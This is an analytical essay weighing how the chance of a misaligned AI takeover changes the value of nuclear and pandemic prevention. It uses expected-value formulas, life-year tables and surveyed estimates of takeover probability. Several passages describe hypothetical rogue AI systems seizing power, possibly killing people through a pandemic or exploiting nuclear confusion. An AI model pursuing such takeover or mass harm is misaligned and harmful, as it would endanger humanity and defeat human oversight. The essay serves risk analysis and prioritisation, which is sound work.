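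Most nuclear wars would leave enough people to try to rebuild. Clare cites Luisa Rodriguez's calculation for 800,000 survivors, or about one person in 10,000. If they were divided into 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about 1 in 5,000. This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, but a long nuclear winter could threaten all of them at once. It also covers only survival, which is easier than rebuilding an industrial society.

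If the survivors did rebuild, they might build AI under worse conditions. Research papers, computer code and perhaps trained models could outlast the organisations that tested AI for safety. Once people had enough chips again, they might make rapid progress without today's rules and expertise. McAleese worries that people in a poorer world would be desperate enough to try almost anything, and that few would listen to calls for caution about a technology that seemed likely to help.

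Alternatively, the survivors might be more careful because they had seen the harm technology can do. There is no evidence about which is more likely, since no society has ever had to develop advanced AI a second time. A catastrophe would certainly kill people, while the ways it might make AI safer are all conjecture, so anyone who gives weight to people now alive has a good reason to prevent it.

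### Protection during a takeover

Even if biosecurity didn't affect whether AI took over, it could affect how many people died. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that measures that don't ultimately prevent a takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. The danger is greater if there are many rogue AI systems, because it is more likely that at least one of them would gain from mass deaths, for example in a pandemic.

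Good masks, clean indoor air and early warning reduce infections whether a pathogen comes from nature, a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an AI system. This argument for prevention relies on fewer assumptions than the idea that pandemic prevention makes countries cooperate on AI. Nobody knows how likely a takeover is to involve a pandemic, or how well these defences would work against one planned by a very capable AI.

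Suppose half of humanity would survive the takeover and live another 40 years. If better defences raised that share by just 0.4 percentage points, they would save about 1.3 billion life-years, roughly as many as removing a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people five years before the takeover. If half of the people saved later died as the AI expanded its industry, the share would have to rise by 0.8 points to give the same benefit.

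Defences such as masks and air filters could be worth more if a takeover attempt failed, because someone they protected might live another 40 years, provided no later attempt succeeded. If the defences made mass killing harder, a weak AI that couldn't be sure of winning without it might lose or decide not to try. A much stronger AI might not need to kill anyone to take power, or could find a method that the defences wouldn't stop.

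Some nuclear measures could help in a similar way. If AI systems have no role in controlling nuclear weapons, a rogue AI has one fewer way to kill people. If countries keep fewer warheads on high alert, a takeover attempt that caused confusion between governments would be less likely to set off a nuclear war by mistake.

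## Combining the parts in one estimate

People deciding whether to fund a vaccine programme don't know whether misaligned AI will later take over, so the programme's expected value depends on the probability of a takeover, p.

### The impersonal view

The simplest case is an impersonal view on which a world run by misaligned AI is worth nothing. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord combines independent risks by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. If b is the chance that a pandemic destroys humanity's future, and V is the value of that future if nothing destroys it, the expected value is

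(1 − b) × (1 − p) × V

Lowering b by an amount d adds d × (1 − p) × V. If a takeover were impossible, it would add d × V. So prevention keeps a share 1 − p of its value. (This ignores the few years before the takeover, which are tiny beside V.)

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an extinction-level pandemic in 2030 and, if humanity survives until then, a 99% chance of an AI takeover in 2040. Preventing the pandemic raises the chance of a good future from 0.99% to 1%. With no risk of takeover, it would raise the chance from 99% to 100%, a gain 100 times as large. If the chance of takeover is 20%, prevention keeps four-fifths of its value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, applies the same rule to any work that improves futures in which no takeover happens.

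The rule fails if the two risks are linked. For example, great-power rivalry could make both war and takeover more likely, which would make wars more common in takeover worlds. Say p is 50%, and the chance of a war is 2% in takeover worlds and 1% in the others. Then only a third of preventable wars are in worlds without a takeover, so prevention keeps a third of its value instead of half. To account for this link, p should be the chance of a takeover in the cases where the catastrophe would have happened without prevention.

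The share also depends on what we compare it with. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* reports Ord's point that some risks are more likely in worlds with high potential. AI is the obvious example, since it might take over but might also help humanity achieve more of its potential. If a future with well-behaved AI is worth twice as much as one without advanced AI, then even with a 50% chance of takeover, preventing extinction is worth as much as it would be in a world without AI.

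### Years gained per death averted

On a person-affecting view, takeover worlds still count for something, because people live through the years before the takeover. Each death averted saves 44 years if there is no takeover, which is the American average implied by Shulman and Thornley's figures. If a takeover kills everyone five years later, it saves five. The average is

44 × (1 − p) + 5 × p

or 36 years at a p of 20%, and 9 years at a p of 90%. If half of people survive the takeover and live another 40 years, the 5 becomes 25, and the averages rise to 40 and 27.

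| p | Takeover after 5 years, everyone dies | Takeover after 15 years, everyone dies | Takeover after 5 years, half survive | Share kept on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 years | 43 years | 43 years | 95% |
| 20% | 36 | 38 | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 27 | 10% |
| 99% | 5 | 15 | 25 | 1% |

These are benefits per death averted, and a takeover also leaves fewer deaths to avert. If a measure would work for 40 years and there is a 50% chance of a takeover in ten, then in half of the futures the measure is useful for only a quarter of its life. Its total benefit falls to about 51% of what it would be without a takeover, slightly less than the 56% that the table implies (24.5 years out of 44). The gap is small because preventing most of the deaths that the measure no longer averts would have gained people only a few years anyway.

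### How likely a takeover is

Most published estimates answer a slightly different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks 241 language models the same question as the researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) give individual figures. The table also includes two 2026 estimates mentioned earlier.

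| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harvard audience | mean 50.5% | nearly the same question |
| Language models, 2026 | about 10% | the researchers' question |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | median 10% | an AI-related event that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI advances rapidly |
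| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | 20% | an outcome that "turns out catastrophic" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom" |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% | "doom" |

None of these figures is an estimate of p. Estimates of extinction are too low, because some takeovers would leave people alive. Estimates for broader categories may be too high, because they can include disasters that people cause with AI's help, without AI taking power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The choice of meaning can change the estimate greatly. Bernard notes that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts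 and superforecasters thought extinction from AI was ten to a hundred times less likely than a catastrophe from AI.

Lists of individual estimates are also unreliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), published a month later, gives 50%. Hinton may have been answering two different questions, but the lists don't make that clear.

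The group estimates also have problems. The researchers answered in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk from AI, so it probably leaned towards concern. The language models were trained on human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate.

The researchers' mean is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. If we treat every respondent as equally likely to be right, the mean is the better summary here, because the years gained fall linearly as p rises and so depend only on the average p. If nobody survives a takeover, the median of 5% implies 42 years gained per death averted, the mean implies about 38, and the Harvard audience's average implies 24. All three are well above the 5 years assumed in the takeover argument.

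### When it might come

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as the median date for AI systems capable enough to take over the world. He meant this as the deadline for alignment, so an actual takeover might come later or never. If it came in 2038, T would be five years for a catastrophe averted in 2033.

Ord also said he couldn't rule out a much earlier date, and mentioned the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's figure of nine months. He thinks 2038 is far enough away that people shouldn't drop every project that takes more than a year or two to produce results, and he would like different people to specialise in different timelines. Pandemic measures that take five years to set up would be useless on Kokotajlo's timeline but useful for several years on Ord's.

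Someone who expects powerful AI very soon should probably use a higher p as well as a shorter T. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without estimating how likely each is. It expects takeover to be more likely in the earlier scenarios, because people would have had less time to prepare and AI would probably improve faster once it was doing the research. Earlier AI may be safer in one respect, though, because current systems pick up a good understanding of human values from human text, and a later kind of AI might not.

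### Which input matters most

Across the range of views people actually hold, p has the largest effect on the benefit to people now alive. If nobody survives a takeover, raising p from 5% to 90% lowers the benefit from 42 years to 9. Delaying the takeover from 5 to 15 years after the averted catastrophe adds half a year if p is 5%, and 9 years if p is 90%. Assuming that half of people survive the takeover adds one year at 5%, and 18 at 90%. So someone who thinks takeover is unlikely can largely ignore the debate about whether AI would spare people, but for a pessimist, assuming that it would spare some can triple the value of prevention.

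For people now alive, any effect of prevention on the chance of takeover is a smaller correction, unless the effect is large. If p is 20%, preventing a war that would kill five of eight billion people saves about 180 billion life-years. If prevention also lowered the chance of takeover, each percentage point would add about 3 billion life-years, or less than 2%. If p is 90%, each point would add about 7%.

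On an impersonal view, the value of a future run by AI can matter as much as p, the probability of AI takeover, at least for catastrophes that would kill everyone. If p is 90% and an AI future is worth a quarter as much as a human one, which is roughly Paul Christiano's guess, preventing extinction keeps about a third of its value. It would keep only a tenth if an AI future were worth nothing.

Whether a programme is worth its cost can depend even more on how well it works. With each life-year valued at $100,000 and a takeover that kills everyone five years after the averted catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme is worth its cost at any p below about 91% if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but only at p below about 3% if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points. These limits are generous, because they still count the benefits of the programme's AI measures.

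The nuclear measures on their own cost at most $10 billion. To justify that cost counting only American lives, they would have to remove about 0.6% of the risk of full-scale nuclear war at a p of 20%, and about 2.4% at a p of 90%. Doubting that arms control and diplomacy can achieve even that much is a better reason to reject these measures than expecting a takeover.

### Whether AI makes other work pointless

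Some people go further than the takeover argument and say that until the AI problem is solved, hardly anything else is worth doing. A team at Rethink Priorities replied that the same could be said of nuclear war. A worldwide nuclear war would also wipe out the benefits of most other work, yet few people think everyone should work only on preventing one. The team accepted that AI may be more likely to end in disaster, may have worse consequences and may be easier to influence while people are still developing it. But it regarded these as differences of degree. Unless an AI catastrophe is very likely, other work keeps most of its value. If the chance of avoiding one is 90%, the work will still have been important in 90% of futures.

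The 1 − p rule supports this reply, but it also shows that a difference of degree can matter a lot. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from nuclear war would reduce the long-term value of other work by 0.1%, while a 50% chance of AI takeover would reduce it by half.

A reader of the team's essay made the more moderate claim that AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50% to 90%. That work would still be far from useless, but the reduction might justify moving a lot of money. The team agreed that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI makes some projects more valuable. One of its examples is restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons, which helps a little when few people know how to make the weapons and much more once AI can supply the knowledge. Another reader made a similar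 point about nuclear and pandemic risks in general, and suggested keeping funding for work on them steady while cutting slower work on poverty, animal welfare and climate.

The size of the cut depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, the cut equals p. For people now alive, if a takeover comes five years later and nobody survives it, a 50% cut requires a p of about 56%. A 90% cut is impossible, because even a certain takeover leaves them 5 of the 44 years. If half of people survive the takeover, the cut can't exceed 43%.

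### Undercutting and outweighing

The strongest complaint from readers was that the team had answered the less important question, because AI work might do more good than anything else even if AI did not reduce the value of other work. The team had deliberately left this comparison out, saying it was too large to settle in one essay.

Showing that an AI takeover would reduce the value of preventing nuclear war and pandemics does little to show that AI safety is a better use of money. Suppose a million dollars spent on pandemic prevention would do 100 units of good without a takeover, and the chance of a takeover reduces that to 50. If the same money would do 20 units of good in AI safety, pandemic prevention is still the better use, and if it would do 200, AI safety would be the better use even without that reduction.

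The risk of takeover does affect the comparison in one way, because the chances of surviving each risk multiply. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% chance to 9% does more good than raising the 40% chance to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). In the paper's experiments, participants who divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

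When p is 90%, reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point is therefore worth about ten times as much as reducing the chance of extinction from a pandemic by the same amount. When p is 10%, it is worth only about 1.1 times as much. In a discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk.

For people now alive, the ratio depends heavily on how many would survive a takeover. If a takeover would kill eight billion people who could otherwise have lived another 39 years, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves about 3.1 billion life-years. The same reduction for a catastrophe that would kill five billion people saves 1.8 billion life-years if p is 20%, and 0.45 billion if p is 90%. But if half of people would survive the takeover and p is 90%, a one-point reduction saves nearly the same amount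 in each case, about 1.5 billion life-years for the takeover and 1.3 billion for the catastrophe.

Takeover risk is probably also larger than the risk from other catastrophes. Forethought's two researchers guess that war, bioweapons and other catastrophes have a 1.5% to 5% chance of ruining the long-term future over about a century, assuming that neither AI nor a tiny group of people seizes control. If p is 20%, eliminating all of those risks would add at most about four percentage points to the chance of a good future, while eliminating takeover risk would add about 19.

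None of this shows how much it costs to reduce a risk by one percentage point. Ord suggests that when we have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a contest that invited criticism of influential texts, argues that we do have some idea which are easier to reduce.

*A critique of The Precipice* argues that scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and that the remaining work is mostly engineering, regulation and policy. Nobody has an equally precise account of how AI would go wrong, so a dollar may remove less of that risk. A high p can also be a sign that AI risk is hard to reduce, because people who think takeover is very likely often expect alignment to be extremely hard.

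AI safety may also need skilled people more than money. Forethought expects this if powerful AI arrives within a couple of years, because new projects couldn't grow fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well. In that case, an experienced AI researcher might have good reason to work on takeover risk while a large foundation continued to fund pandemic defences.

If a takeover is certain whatever anyone does, AI safety work can't prevent it, but preventing a nuclear war or pandemic still gives people five more years. So the case for moving money to AI safety is strongest when takeover is likely but people can still make it less likely.

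### What someone must believe to conclude that prevention is worth little

"Little" could mean little in absolute terms or little compared with what prevention would be worth without a takeover. The absolute claim is very hard to defend, because even if p is 90% and no one survives a takeover, preventing a war that kills five billion people saves as many years of life as preventing a billion ordinary deaths.

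For the relative claim, take a quarter of the usual value as the threshold, or 11 years per death averted. Someone who counts only people now alive then has to believe all of the following:

- A takeover is very likely. If it comes five years after the averted catastrophe and kills everyone, p has to be at least 85%.
- It comes soon. At a p of 90%, it has to follow the averted catastrophe within about seven years.
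- Almost nobody lives through it. At a p of 90% and a gap of five years, no more than about 6% of people can survive and live another 40 years.
- Preventing the catastrophe doesn't make the takeover much less likely.

On the impersonal view, the threshold for p is 75%, and the length of the gap hardly matters. But anyone who relies on this view also has to believe that a future run by misaligned AI is worth close to nothing, or is bad enough to cancel part of the value of the good futures. Yudkowsky's published views come close to meeting the conditions on both lists. Someone who shares the AI researchers' average estimate of 16% doesn't meet the first condition on either list, even if they agree with Yudkowsky about everything that would happen after a takeover.
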